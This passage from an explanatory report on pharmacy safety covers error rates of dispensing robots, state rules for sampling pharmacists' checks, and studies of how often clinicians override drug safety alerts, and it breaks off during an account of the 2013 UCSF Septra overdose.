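| Errors caught at the final check | 324 (0.204%) | 50 (0.044%) |
| of which wrong strength | 83 | 0 |
| of which wrong drug | 39 | 1 |
| Errors found after leaving the pharmacy | 24 (0.015%) | 2 (0.002%) |

Miscellaneous errors, such as putting medicines into the wrong labelled bag, did not become rarer. Staff caught 16 before the change and 17 in the last three months, when there were fewer orders. As with barcodes in Boston, the machines removed only the kinds of mistakes they were built to prevent.

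The Kobe figures also bear on whether pharmacists become worse at catching errors when errors are rare. Known errors fell from about 1 in 460 orders before the change to 1 in 2,200 in the last three months, while the share that pharmacists caught went from 93% (324 of 348) to 96% (50 of 52). These figures show no decline, but they don't rule one out. The count of missed errors includes only those that a nurse, patient or someone else noticed and that staff recorded. Because the last period had so few errors, a handful of unnoticed ones would change its percentage a good deal.

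The Kobe study had no comparison hospital, and its error counts depended on staff recording what they found, but studies elsewhere had similar results. Rodriguez-Gonzalez, Herranz-Alonso and Escudero-Vilaplana (2019), in *Robotic dispensing improves patient safety, inventory management, and staff satisfaction*, found fewer dispensing errors after a Spanish hospital's outpatient pharmacy began using robots, and the review *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* reports significant reductions from central hospital robots. There is good evidence that robots fill prescriptions more accurately than people, but less evidence about the effects of dropping the final check, which the Kobe pharmacists kept throughout.

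### Four states' rules

In the United States, each state's board of pharmacy decides what a pharmacist must check. Ohio Administrative Code's *Automated pharmacy systems* requires a trial followed by sampling. For the first 45 days, a pharmacist checks everything the robot dispenses, and the robot must be at least 99.985% accurate unless the board agrees otherwise. After that, the pharmacy must review at least 5% of prescriptions across the robot's daily working hours. If the robot selects a wrong drug, pharmacists must immediately return to checking everything until the pharmacy can document that it has found and dealt with the cause and that the errors have stopped.

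A pharmacist must still authorise each patient's order before the robot fills it. Technicians may stock the machine by barcode without a pharmacist checking each container, but a pharmacist has to review the barcode process every quarter. According to the Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *Automated Pharmacy Systems* (2021), a guide to the rule, approval covers one site only, so a hospital group has to run a separate trial in each building where it uses a robot.

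In August 2026, the board proposed keeping the 45 days and the 99.985% but cutting the sample to 2% for robots that dispense more than 10,000 dosage units a day. The draft would also require the manufacturer or vendor to revalidate the robot at least once a year and after any material change. Staff who stock the robot would have to scan barcodes rather than type them in, which would rule out the shortcut that Boston's technicians found. Comments closed on 30 September. In the board's rulemaking process, this consultation comes before the board approves a rule for filing (Ohio Board of Pharmacy, 2026).

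Iowa once had a sampling rule for hospital-style robots that pack single doses. Iowa Administrative Code's *Centralized unit dose AMDS* (automated medication distribution system) required pharmacists to check every dose for at least 60 days. If the robot was at least 99.7% accurate, the pharmacy could then check either 5% of doses every day or all the doses on one day each month. If a later check found accuracy below 99.7%, pharmacists had to check every dose again until the robot had met the standard for three days in a row. The state rescinded the chapter in March 2018 (Iowa Administrative Code, 2026).

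The replacement, Iowa Administrative Code's *Automated medication distribution system (AMDS)* (2024), distinguished between machines by what they do to the drug. A package needed no second check if a pharmacist had verified it before it went into the machine and the machine only added a patient's label. If the machine counted or packed the drug, a pharmacist had to verify the result. Iowa Administrative Code's *AMDS* (2025) keeps this division but exempts machines in licensed institutions, which follow their own procedures. A robot that fetches sealed packages can therefore work without sample checks, while a pharmacist must check every vial that a robot fills in a community pharmacy.

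Virginia also has pharmacists check what goes into the robot. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Robotic pharmacy systems* requires a pharmacist to review all orders entered into the robot's computer, and to inspect the label and contents of every drug packaged for the robot before it is loaded. Pharmacists must also check everything staff pick by hand. If the robot selects a wrong drug, the pharmacy must correct the cause before returning to full operation. The pharmacy must keep quarterly reports on the robot's accuracy, but the rule sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require checking a fixed sample of the output.

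Virginia does require a random 5% sample every day for carousels, where a technician takes the drug out. A technician must scan each unit, and a nurse must scan it again before giving it. A hospital that can't scan every unit on the way out may instead have two technicians inspect all the units, each scanning one unit of each drug. Scanning one dose per batch failed on Boston's open shelves, so this alternative depends heavily on the two technicians inspecting the rest carefully.

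Texas counts certain earlier checks as the final check. Under the Texas State Board of Pharmacy's *Operational Standards* (2017), a pharmacist can meet the requirement by verifying that staff have stocked the machine correctly and by checking the data entry for each new prescription. Once the pharmacist releases the order, the machine must then produce the labelled product without human help. The pharmacy must also test the machine's accuracy at least monthly, instead of every six months. The board has since amended this section, with the latest changes taking effect in March 2026, according to its *Recent Adopted Rule Changes* (2026).

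Texas has also allowed one machine to check another machine's output. NACDS (2018), the trade association for chain drugstores, reported that in May 2018 the board adopted amendments allowing a check by an automated device to count as the final check. The conditions in the 2017 text included monthly tests of the device and a pharmacist's prior check of the packaged drug and the order.

### What a sample can find

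Suppose a hospital robot in Ohio dispenses 5,000 doses a day, roughly the number The Ohio Star reports for an XR2 at The Christ Hospital in Cincinnati. The 45-day trial then covers 225,000 doses. At 99.985% accuracy, up to 33 of them can be wrong.

Ohio's limit is strict compared with human work. In Boston before barcodes, the rate of target errors after the pharmacist's check was 0.37%, about 25 times Ohio's limit. Iowa's old limit of 0.3% was close to Boston's rate and would have allowed 900 errors in a 60-day trial at this volume.

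The trial counts only the errors that pharmacists notice. If they catch 79%, as they did in Boston, a robot with 33 recorded errors has made about 42. The trial is also a weaker test for small pharmacies, because Ohio sets its length in days rather than doses. At 500 doses a day, the trial covers 22,500 doses and allows 3 errors, so a robot with twice the permitted error rate would still have about a one in ten chance of passing. At 5,000 doses a day, the same robot would have almost no chance of passing.

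After the trial, pharmacists check 250 doses a day. If the robot gets 1 dose in 10,000 wrong, which is good enough to pass the trial, it makes an error about every two days. Each wrong dose has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the pharmacists will find the first one after 40 days on average, by which time about 19 others will have left the pharmacy. About one time in twenty, they will find no errors in the first four months.

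The average of 19 missed errors does not depend on the error rate. If each wrong dose has a 5% chance of being checked, the first catch comes on average at the twentieth error. A lower error rate or a smaller pharmacy only means that those twenty errors take longer to occur. With a 2% sample, the average rises to 49 missed errors. Under Ohio's proposal, a pharmacy whose robot goes from 9,900 doses a day to 10,100 could therefore cut its daily checks from 495 to 202, which would more than double the average number of scattered errors missed before the first catch.

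Samples work much better on errors that come in batches. If staff load the wrong drug and it affects 100 doses in a day, the chance that a 5% sample misses all 100 is 0.95 to the hundredth power, or 0.6%, so the pharmacists have a 99% chance of finding the mistake. If it affects only 10 doses, their chance of finding it falls to 40%.

The table below compares three sampling schemes at 5,000 doses a day, assuming the sample is random and the checker recognises every wrong dose in it. The 2% row is only for comparison, since Ohio's proposal would keep a robot of this size at 5%.

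| Scheme | Doses checked in 30 days | Average wait to find a steady 1-in-10,000 error | Wrong doses dispensed meanwhile | Chance of finding a one-day fault affecting 100 doses | Same, 10 doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every day | 7,500 | 40 days | About 20 | 99% | 40% |
| 2% every day | 3,000 | 100 days | About 50 | 87% | 18% |
| All doses on one day a month | 5,000 | About 60 days | About 30 | 3% | 3% |

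Iowa's monthly option is worst at catching short-lived faults, because a mistake that lasts a day has only a one in thirty chance of falling on the day of the check. If a wrongly filled compartment affects 10 doses a day and stays that way, the monthly check will find it, but on average only after 15 days and 150 wrong doses. The daily sample would find it after about 20 wrong doses. People may also load the machine more carefully on a day when they know a pharmacist will check everything.

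Iowa's two options were also unequal in how they treated errors. A pharmacy that found 15 errors in 5,000 doses on its monthly checking day could carry on sampling, because its accuracy was still 99.7%. In a daily sample of 250, a single error lowered accuracy to 99.6%, which was enough to bring back full checking if each day's sample counted as a separate check. A pharmacy that chose the monthly option did fewer checks and was far less likely to have to return to full checking.

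Ohio's rules have a similar mismatch between the trial and the sampling that follows. A robot that picks the wrong drug once in 10,000 doses would make 22 or 23 errors in the trial and almost certainly pass. Afterwards, errors found in the sample would return it to full checking about every 40 days. Only a wrong drug triggers that return, however. A robot that sometimes delivers the right drug in the wrong quantity could stay on sampling unless the pharmacy acts on the errors through its own quality programme.

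The arithmetic also assumes a random sample, but Ohio's rule doesn't use the word "random". If a pharmacist takes all 250 doses from the first bags of the morning and someone fills a cell wrongly at noon, that day's check will miss the error. The requirement to review prescriptions over the robot's working hours should prevent the worst of this, if pharmacies take it to mean that they must spread the checks through the day.

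Sampling also makes an error-free record harder to interpret. Justin Gamble, who directs pharmacy services at The Christ Hospital and is a co-author of Lin's study, told The Ohio Star that the XR2 had dispensed about 600,000 doses with no errors, and that "robots don't make mistakes". If the 600,000 include the trial, pharmacists checked 225,000 of them in full and perhaps 19,000 of the rest. Finding no errors in 244,000 checked doses is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1 in 80,000. At that rate, the robot would dispense a wrong dose every 16 days on average, although the rate would still be about a twelfth of what Ohio allows.

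### Time saved and errors let through

Pharmacies want to check only a sample mainly because checking takes time. Lin and colleagues calculated that the carousel and the XR2 together saved the work of 0.77 full-time pharmacists and 1.76 technicians. In Kobe, the median time a pharmacist spent filling a prescription fell from 60 seconds to 23, although the total time per prescription stayed at about a minute because support staff and the robot took over the rest of the work. The Kobe pharmacists still checked everything, so a pharmacy can get part of the time savings from a robot without giving up the full check.

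The value of checking every dose depends mostly on the robot's error rate. If a pharmacist needs five seconds per dose, checking all 5,000 doses takes about seven hours a day, and checking 250 takes about 20 minutes. If the pharmacist catches 79% of errors, full checking at Iowa's old limit of 3 errors in 1,000 would catch one error for every 35 minutes of work, and few people would argue for dropping it. At 1 error in 10,000, each catch would take nearly 18 hours, and at 1 in 80,000, about 140 hours. A pharmacist could probably prevent more harm in 140 hours by reviewing orders or talking to patients.

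Checkers may also catch fewer errors in those hours than the calculation assumes, because the vigilance decrement and the rare-target effect would both be expected to lower the 79% detection rate. The Kobe results are somewhat reassuring for an error rate of 1 in 2,200, but they don't cover the lower rates expected of these robots. A shorter check of 250 doses is probably easier to do attentively, though errors are just as rare in it.

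But the patients who receive the unchecked doses bear the risk. Over 40 days at 1 error in 10,000, full checking at Boston's detection rate would stop about 16 of the 20 wrong doses, and the sample would stop one. Nearly half of the wrong-drug, wrong-strength and similar errors in Boston were potentially harmful. If the same held for a robot's errors, the pharmacy would let through about seven more potentially harmful doses in 40 days to save about 260 hours of pharmacists' time. In a hospital, the nurse's bedside scan should stop some of these, but it can't detect wrong tablets under a correct barcode, and community pharmacy patients don't have a nurse to scan their doses.

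Replacing full checks with samples is worthwhile only if pharmacists use the hours saved for something better. The stated purpose of Iowa's rule letting technicians do the final check (Iowa Administrative Code, *Chapter 552*, 2025) is to redirect pharmacists' time to clinical services. At one Wisconsin pharmacy that had made this change, time spent on patient care more than doubled. Gamble expected the robot to free staff for other work without affecting staffing. The Ohio rule doesn't require pharmacies to use the time this way, and a pharmacy could employ fewer pharmacists instead.

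Checking the robot's inputs avoids part of the dilemma. A careful inspection of 500 freshly packed tablets by a pharmacist before anyone loads them can prevent 500 wrong doses, whereas sampling the output finds the mistake only after some have gone out. Virginia's and Texas's rules suit errors in packaging and stocking, which a robot multiplies, but are less suited to faults in the robot itself, which inspecting the stock cannot reveal. A small random sample of the output would help catch those faults, and a pharmacy can combine the two checks, as Ohio does in a weaker form with its quarterly review of barcode stocking.

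Pharmacies are also free to check more than the minimum. If a pharmacy doubled Ohio's sample to 10%, the first scattered error it caught would be, on average, the 10th instead of the 20th, and its chance of finding a fault affecting 10 doses would rise from 40% to 65%.

A larger sample doesn't help if the pharmacist fails to recognise a wrong dose. At Boston's detection rate, the 40-day wait becomes 51 days, and if two tablets look nearly identical, a pharmacist may miss every mix-up between them. A pharmacy could measure how often this happens by planting a few errors in the daily sample. None of the four states' rules requires this, so a month without a recorded error could mean that the robot made none or that the pharmacist overlooked them.

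## Drug safety alerts and how often they are overridden

Reviewing safety alerts is nearly the opposite of checking an accurate robot's output, because software has already flagged each order as possibly dangerous, and most flags are false alarms. Doctors and pharmacists override the large majority of alerts, more than nine in ten at many hospitals. Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to fatigue and how much to good judgement.

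### How software produces an alert

A hospital's drug warnings usually come from a licensed database of drugs that interact with or duplicate each other. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019), a study at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore, describes the hospital's database, supplied by the American company First DataBank. The database grades interactions as contraindicated, severe, intermediate or mild. When a doctor enters an order, the record system compares the new drug with the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies. The hospital decides which grades are serious enough to interrupt the doctor. Until 2014, Bayview's staff saw alerts for every interaction graded above mild.

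Many false alarms come from what the simple alert rules leave out. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, explain that software at the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium screens for interactions seven days either side of a new order, so it can warn about two drugs that the patient never takes together. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, describe doctors in Riyadh combining tablets of different strengths to make a 9 mg dose of warfarin, which prevents clotting. Each extra tablet strength can set off a duplicate-drug alert.

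Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues (2022) report in *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* that dose alerts at a hospital in Jeddah did not account for the patient's weight or kidney function. The software also sometimes treated the salt solution given with a drug as part of the drug that had caused an allergy. Allergy alerts can be broad even when they work as designed. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) found that fewer than one in ten alerts at a hospital in Alabama concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record. The rest concerned a drug from the same class or a related group.

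Hospitals could switch off many of these alerts, but they have reasons not to. The US government's incentive scheme for electronic records required interaction alerts (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014, *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*), and Belgium has also offered hospitals money to install them. Reviewing alerts one by one takes a lot of expert time, and doctors disagree about which ones are safe to switch off. Hospitals may also worry about lawsuits. If a patient is harmed after a hospital has switched off the relevant warning, a lawyer can trace the harm to that decision, whereas a false alarm wastes only a few seconds. A supplier that sells one database to many hospitals probably has even more reason to include every plausible interaction.

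### One order, two reviewers

Suppose a doctor in Leuven moves a patient from injections of one anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clotting, to tablets of another. Taking both at once could cause serious bleeding. Both orders fall within the screening period, so an alert interrupts the doctor even if the injections will stop before the tablets start. The hospital puts this pair in its top severity group, so the doctor has to type a reason and enter a password to continue. Doctors usually answer that the patient won't take the two drugs together.

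A pharmacist later reads that reason and checks it against the patient's record. If the two drugs do overlap, the pharmacist writes a recommendation in the record and phones the doctor if the risk is severe. The software then mutes the alert for that patient on the pharmacist's list for 14 days.

Doctors overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 top-severity alerts that appeared over two years. Pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and recommended a change in 453, or 3.2%. Doctors accepted 79% of the recommendations. Among 8,159 reviewed overrides for pairs of anticoagulants, the pharmacists found 88 in which both prescriptions were active at the same time. Doctors accepted the pharmacists' advice in all 88 cases, although a doctor had already seen the warning, typed a reason and entered a password to override it.

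The pharmacists' review takes half of one full-time post, which also covers other checks, and produced about four recommendations a week for these interactions. Pharmacists intervened in 1% of anticoagulant overrides but in nearly 13% of overrides involving certain cholesterol drugs taken with certain antibiotics.

The pharmacist's own software often raises alerts during order verification, and it may raise more than the doctor saw. At one children's hospital, pharmacists received about 59 alerts per 100 orders and prescribers about 20 (Simpao, Ahumada and Desai, 2015, *Optimization of drug-drug interaction alert rules*). A doctor and a pharmacist can also both dismiss warnings about the same order, as happened before the San Francisco overdose of 2013.

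A doctor's stated reason for an override often gives the pharmacist little useful information. In Riyadh, staff typed a free-text reason for 13,461 overrides, and about two thirds of the entries were nonsense such as "CCCC". *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (Grizzle, Mahmood and Ko, 2007), a study at US veterans' hospitals, found that 53% of prescribers gave no clinical justification. A pharmacist who sees such an entry knows that the doctor dismissed the alert but not whether the doctor considered it. If the pharmacist assumes the doctor had a good reason, the pharmacist's review is no longer independent of the doctor's.

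### Override rates for doctors and pharmacists

Most studies measure how often prescribers override alerts. Bryant and colleagues recorded four days of alerts in a large American teaching hospital system, where 461 doctors overrode 2,280 of 2,455 alerts (93%). Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, found a lower rate, 73.3%, over three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital. In England, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, observed prescribers on three cardiology wards. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covered primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where the software had already screened out many unimportant drug interactions.

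Override rates for pharmacists are much harder to find. The clearest figure comes from North York General Hospital in Toronto, where pharmacists handled more than half of all drug alerts, about 60 per pharmacist per day. Chan (2022), in *Customization of Order Alerts through Filters*, reports that they overrode 98.1%.

| Who overrode | Setting | Type of alert | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
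| Doctors (Bryant and colleagues) | US teaching hospitals | Interactions and allergies | 93% |
| Prescribers (Nanji and colleagues) | 793-bed teaching hospital | Interactions, allergies and duplicates | 73% |
| Doctors (Van De Sijpe and colleagues) | Leuven hospital | Most severe interactions | 88% |
| Mostly doctors (Alsaidan and colleagues) | Two Riyadh hospitals | Eleven types, mainly duplicates | 95% |
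| Prescribers (Masud and colleagues) | Alabama hospital | Allergies | 99% |
| Prescribers (Bell and colleagues) | English cardiology wards | Drug alerts seen by observers | 69% |
| Prescribers (*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*) | US primary care | Screened interactions | 60% |
| Pharmacists (Chan) | Toronto hospital | All drug alerts | 98% |
| Pharmacists (Simpao and colleagues) | Children's hospital | Interactions | 93% |

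The two lowest override rates come from the practices with screened alerts and the wards where prescribers knew they were being watched. Both results are what one would expect if people override irrelevant alerts and take more care when watched, though neither comparison proves a cause.

Two other studies that include pharmacists give no override rate because they covered only overridden alerts. Naeem and colleagues counted 11,350 such alerts in Jeddah over four months. Zhao, Schneider and Decker, in *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts*, counted 93,010 over three months in late 2024 at nine Johns Hopkins outpatient pharmacies. Of these, 36% were for duplicate treatments, 29% for food interactions and only 7% for drug interactions. The duplicate rule counted expired prescriptions as current, so a drug the patient had stopped taking could trigger an alert.

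The Johns Hopkins pharmacists had four buttons for explaining an override, and 89% of the time they chose the first in the row, "Clinician Reviewed". The system required them to respond only to alerts for the two most serious grades of drug interaction, and they added a comment to 78 of their 6,923 overrides of these alerts. The median prescription review produced 2 overrides, but one produced 89.

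*Nature and frequency of drug therapy alerts generated by clinical decision support* (Heringa, Floor-Schreudering and colleagues, 2016) found that pharmacy software raised at least one alert for 43% of the 1.7 million prescriptions it analysed from 123 Dutch community pharmacies. In an earlier study, *Nature and management of duplicate medication alerts* (Heringa, Floor and colleagues, 2015), Dutch community pharmacists recorded how they responded to 1,272 duplicate medication alerts. They took some action on 32%, such as advising the patient or correcting the record, but changed the treatment only five times. They contacted someone or changed something outside the record for 40% of alerts when the patient was receiving the drug for the first time, compared with 14% for refills. They evidently weren't dismissing alerts at random, although knowing they had to write down each response may have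 affected what they did.

### Why a high override rate can be correct

An override rate alone does not show how many real problems a reviewer catches. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts require action. A reviewer who overrides 93% of them dismisses 930 and acts on 70. Those 70 could include all 50 real problems and 20 false alarms, or they could all be false alarms. The reviewer catches every real problem in the first case and none in the second, but the override rate is 93% in both. A perfect reviewer would override 95%. A reviewer who overrode only 73% would act on 270 alerts, at least 220 of them needlessly.

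The assumed base rate of 5% is realistic. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers read the records behind 382 alerts and judged 28 of them (7.3%) clinically relevant. The share among all alerts may be higher, because the researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. For a set of alerts like this one, a perfect reviewer would override 92.7%, almost exactly the rate Bryant and colleagues found.

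The Leuven figures allow a rough estimate of how many important alerts doctors acted on. If the overrides that pharmacists didn't review were like the ones they reviewed, about 1,070 of the 33,888 overridden alerts should have led to a change. Doctors accepted another 4,521 alerts. If all of those were important, doctors acted on about 81% of the important alerts while overriding 88% of all alerts. The 81% is probably too high, because doctors must have accepted some false alarms.

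A pharmacist who overrides an alert may still act on it, for example by dismissing it to clear the screen and then ringing the doctor. Zhao and colleagues could not see any changes pharmacists made after responding to an alert. An override also doesn't show whether the pharmacist warned the patient. When reporters brought dangerous pairs of prescriptions to 255 pharmacies, many gave no warning.

### How many overrides were mistakes

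Several research groups have reviewed patients' records to judge whether individual overrides were appropriate. Nanji and colleagues considered about 60% appropriate, though the rate varied widely by type of alert: 98% for duplicate alerts, 96.5% for allergy alerts, and only 2.2% for alerts suggesting a different drug because of the patient's poor kidney function. Another study of kidney-related alerts, *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, found that only 29.4% of 289 sampled overrides were appropriate.

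In the Harvard-affiliated practices, reviewers considered 68% of 496 overrides appropriate. The other overrides exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure, heart damage, or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much serotonin. The researchers sampled the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so the result may not hold for their colleagues.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that the share of appropriate overrides of drug interaction alerts ranged from 0% to 95% across studies. Reviewers working on the same study agreed closely, so the spread probably comes from differences in criteria, alert rules and patients. For allergy alerts, Nanji and colleagues found nearly all overrides justified, but a study in Riyadh found only 62% appropriate for one kind of allergy alert and 43% for another,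 among the lowest rates in that study.

In the Alabama data, prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts for patients with a potentially life-threatening reaction on record and 98.9% for patients with a milder one. A doctor who weighed each warning would presumably hesitate more over a record of anaphylaxis than one of nausea, so the similar rates may mean that prescribers weren't reading the alerts. But 70% of all the alerts concerned a drug the patient had received before, so most of the overrides may have been justified whatever the recorded reaction. Masud and colleagues consider both explanations possible, and report that doctors told them informally that they expect false alarms and pick a meaningless reason for the override.

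There is little comparable evidence about pharmacists' own overrides. In Leuven, pharmacists agreed with 96.8% of the doctors' overrides, but nobody checked the pharmacists' judgments. Naeem and colleagues assessed pharmacists' responses and found that the odds of an appropriate response were about 1.5 times as high for allergy alerts as for other alerts. They also report that pharmacists did worse on dose alerts, but the confidence interval includes no difference. In Toronto, pharmacists overrode every alert in one of the two allergy categories. If any of those alerts required a change, the pharmacists either missed it or dealt with it outside the alert system.

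There is less evidence on whether overrides harm patients than on whether reviewers judge them appropriate. Masud and colleagues cite a study in which inappropriate overrides were associated with a six-fold increase in the risk of an adverse drug event. Some increase is to be expected, because reviewers call an override inappropriate when they think it dangerous, but the result suggests that their judgements identify real risks. Alshehri and Alanazi (2023), in *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, cite an estimate that it took 331 alerts to prevent one adverse event. If this held for the Toronto pharmacists, each would prevent an adverse event about every five and a half working days, and nearly all the other alerts would make no difference.

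### The dispute over alert fatigue

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to alerts because they see too many. In Alshehri and Alanazi's survey of 106 hospital pharmacists, 88% agreed that important alerts go ignored because there are so many. But a busy pharmacist can't easily tell whether a quick dismissal comes from fatigue or experience.

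Bryant and colleagues tested whether alert fatigue leads to overrides by comparing doctors who saw many alerts with doctors who saw few. The number of alerts explained only 3% of the variation in override rates, which could easily be chance, and they concluded that fatigue did not seem to contribute. But the doctors saw an average of 1.3 alerts a day, which is hardly enough to cause fatigue, so the result is a poor guide to pharmacists who see 60. The doctors also overrode 93% of alerts, which left little room for the rate to rise.

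Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, divided alert fatigue into overload, in which a person has too much information to pick out what matters, and desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as it becomes familiar. They studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received 1.3 million reminders about routine care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 drug alerts.

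Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. A clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14% if they received one more per visit. Acceptance also fell by a tenth for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits made no difference, so the effect seems to come from the reminders and not from how busy the clinician was. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not steadily decline, which is evidence against desensitisation. However, the paper cites another study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

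These findings apply mainly to reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so acceptance could hardly fall further. The estimated effect of repetition was similar in size for drug alerts and reminders, but for drug alerts it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The effect of repetition may also reflect sound judgment, since a doctor who has considered a warning and decided to continue the drug has good reason to dismiss the same warning a month later.

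Differences between prescribers are just as hard to interpret. In the study of kidney-related alerts, prescribers who received more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while those who received fewer overrode about 70%. Fatigue could explain the difference, or the first group might have treated more patients with kidney disease and known more about the drugs. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need to compare how the same prescribers respond to the same alerts before and after other alerts are removed.

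### What happened when hospitals removed alerts

In January 2014, Bayview stopped showing alerts for drug interactions of intermediate severity, expecting this to remove about three quarters of its interaction alerts. The share of orders that raised any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* reports that the share of alerts staff accepted rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. Reduced fatigue may not explain even this small rise, because the remaining interaction alerts were the more serious ones, which staff may always have accepted more often. Staff accepted duplicate alerts as often as before and allergy alerts slightly less often, so seeing fewer interaction alerts did not make them more responsive to these other alerts.

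The Bayview counts also show a possible drawback. Among orders that raised a single alert, staff accepted 398 interaction alerts in the five months before the change and 175 in the five months after. Although the acceptance rate nearly doubled, staff withdrew less than half as many orders because of interaction warnings. Nobody assessed how many of the lost withdrawals would have been useful.

The Toronto hospital filtered out certain duplicate alerts and shortened how long the software kept checking discontinued drugs. Alerts per pharmacist fell from about 60 a day to 27. Pharmacists said they had more time for the remaining alerts, but their override rate fell only from 98.1% to 97.3%, and it rose slightly for drug interaction alerts. Each pharmacist accepted about 0.7 alerts a day, down from about 1.1. Chan found no increase in medication incidents, though this relied on staff reporting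 them.

The children's hospital provides the strongest evidence for alert fatigue. It switched off irrelevant interaction rules in three rounds between 2011 and 2014, and pharmacists' alerts fell from 59 to 25 per 100 orders. Simpao and colleagues also analyzed interaction alerts from the rules the hospital had left unchanged. Pharmacists overrode 93.1% of these before the first round and 85.7% after the third, when they were seeing fewer alerts overall, so the share they acted on roughly doubled. The study had no comparison hospital, so something else that changed over those three years could explain the difference. But because it tracked the same kind of alert throughout, it avoids Bayview's problem of comparing a milder mix of alerts with a more serious one.

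Another approach is to make serious alerts look different from trivial ones. Alshehri and Alanazi cite a comparison of two hospitals in which doctors accepted all of the most severe warnings where the software separated warnings by severity, and 34% where it did not. However, compliance would also be perfect if the software blocked the order, and would then show little about whether doctors paid attention. A top severity grade also doesn't make an alert relevant. The Leuven and Jeddah alerts were all in the top group, and Naeem and colleagues calculated that refining 14 alerts and turning off 4 would remove 32% of those in Jeddah.

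### Filters that use more information

Software can also check whether a known risk applies to the patient before showing an alert. Naeem and colleagues cite a system that assessed each patient's risk of dangerously high potassium and reduced alerts about that risk by 92.8%. Heringa's *Better specification of triggers to reduce the number of drug interaction alerts* reports a simulation on Dutch pharmacy data in which more precise rules for ten interactions cut alerts for those interactions by 93% and all interaction alerts by 28%.

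Masud and colleagues propose using a patient's own history to filter allergy alerts. In 52% of the Alabama alerts, the patient had received the drug after the allergy was recorded, and in 70% the patient had received it at some time. They suggest that software could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts. But an administration record shows only that a nurse gave the drug, so this method relies on the assumption that the patient tolerated it.

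Machine learning could replace hand-written rules. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, describes programs that learn how each prescriber responds to alerts and suppress them accordingly. Single-site studies have shown that this is feasible.

A program trained on overrides learns which alerts doctors dismiss, and these may differ from the alerts they can safely dismiss. Nanji and colleagues judged that almost 98% of the overrides they reviewed for kidney-based drug suggestions were inappropriate. A program that treated those overrides as correct answers would learn to hide the alerts that doctors most needed to heed. Training it on expert judgements would avoid this, but at a relevance rate of 7.3%, experts would have to read nearly 1,400 patient records to find 100 examples of useful alerts.

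Override rates can't show whether such a filter is safe, because they cover only the alerts that people see. The rate could fall even if the filter hid dangerous interactions along with harmless ones. A hospital could test the filter by first running it in the background, with every alert still visible, and asking pharmacists to review a random sample of the alerts it would have hidden.

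## A 38-fold overdose at a San Francisco hospital in 2013

In 2013, a doctor and a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) each dismissed a correct alert about the same order. A 16-year-old patient swallowed 38½ tablets of the antibiotic Septra when he should have taken one. Robert Wachter, who ran the hospital's medical service, heard colleagues discuss the case at a meeting, interviewed everyone involved and built his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015) around it. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care*, he calls it "one remarkable error" in a completely computerised hospital. Few errors have left such a full record of how they got past every check, but a single case can't give a detection rate, and the participants explained their decisions after they knew the result.

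### From one tablet to 38½

The boy had NEMO deficiency syndrome, a rare genetic disease that leaves patients vulnerable to infection, and had come in for a colonoscopy. At home he took one Septra tablet twice a day, Wachter says in the 2015 Lean Blog podcast interview *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare*. Septra was one of about a dozen drugs he was taking, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015).

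The doctor's first order for Septra was correct. Children's doses usually depend on body weight, so she entered this one in milligrams per kilogram (mg/kg) and let the software do the multiplication. The result did not match the tablets available. Following hospital policy, the pharmacist asked her to re-enter the order with a rounded dose of 160 mg, or one tablet. (Septra contains two drugs, and doctors state the dose by the amount of one of them, trimethoprim.)

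She typed 160, meaning the total dose. But the hospital's record system, made by the American company Epic, defaulted to the unit last used, as Salber (2015), in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, explains. The system therefore recorded 160 mg/kg. The number of tablets implies that the boy weighed about 38.5 kg, which gives:

- **Intended dose:** 160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 1 tablet
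- **Dose entered:** 160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg, and 6,160 mg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets

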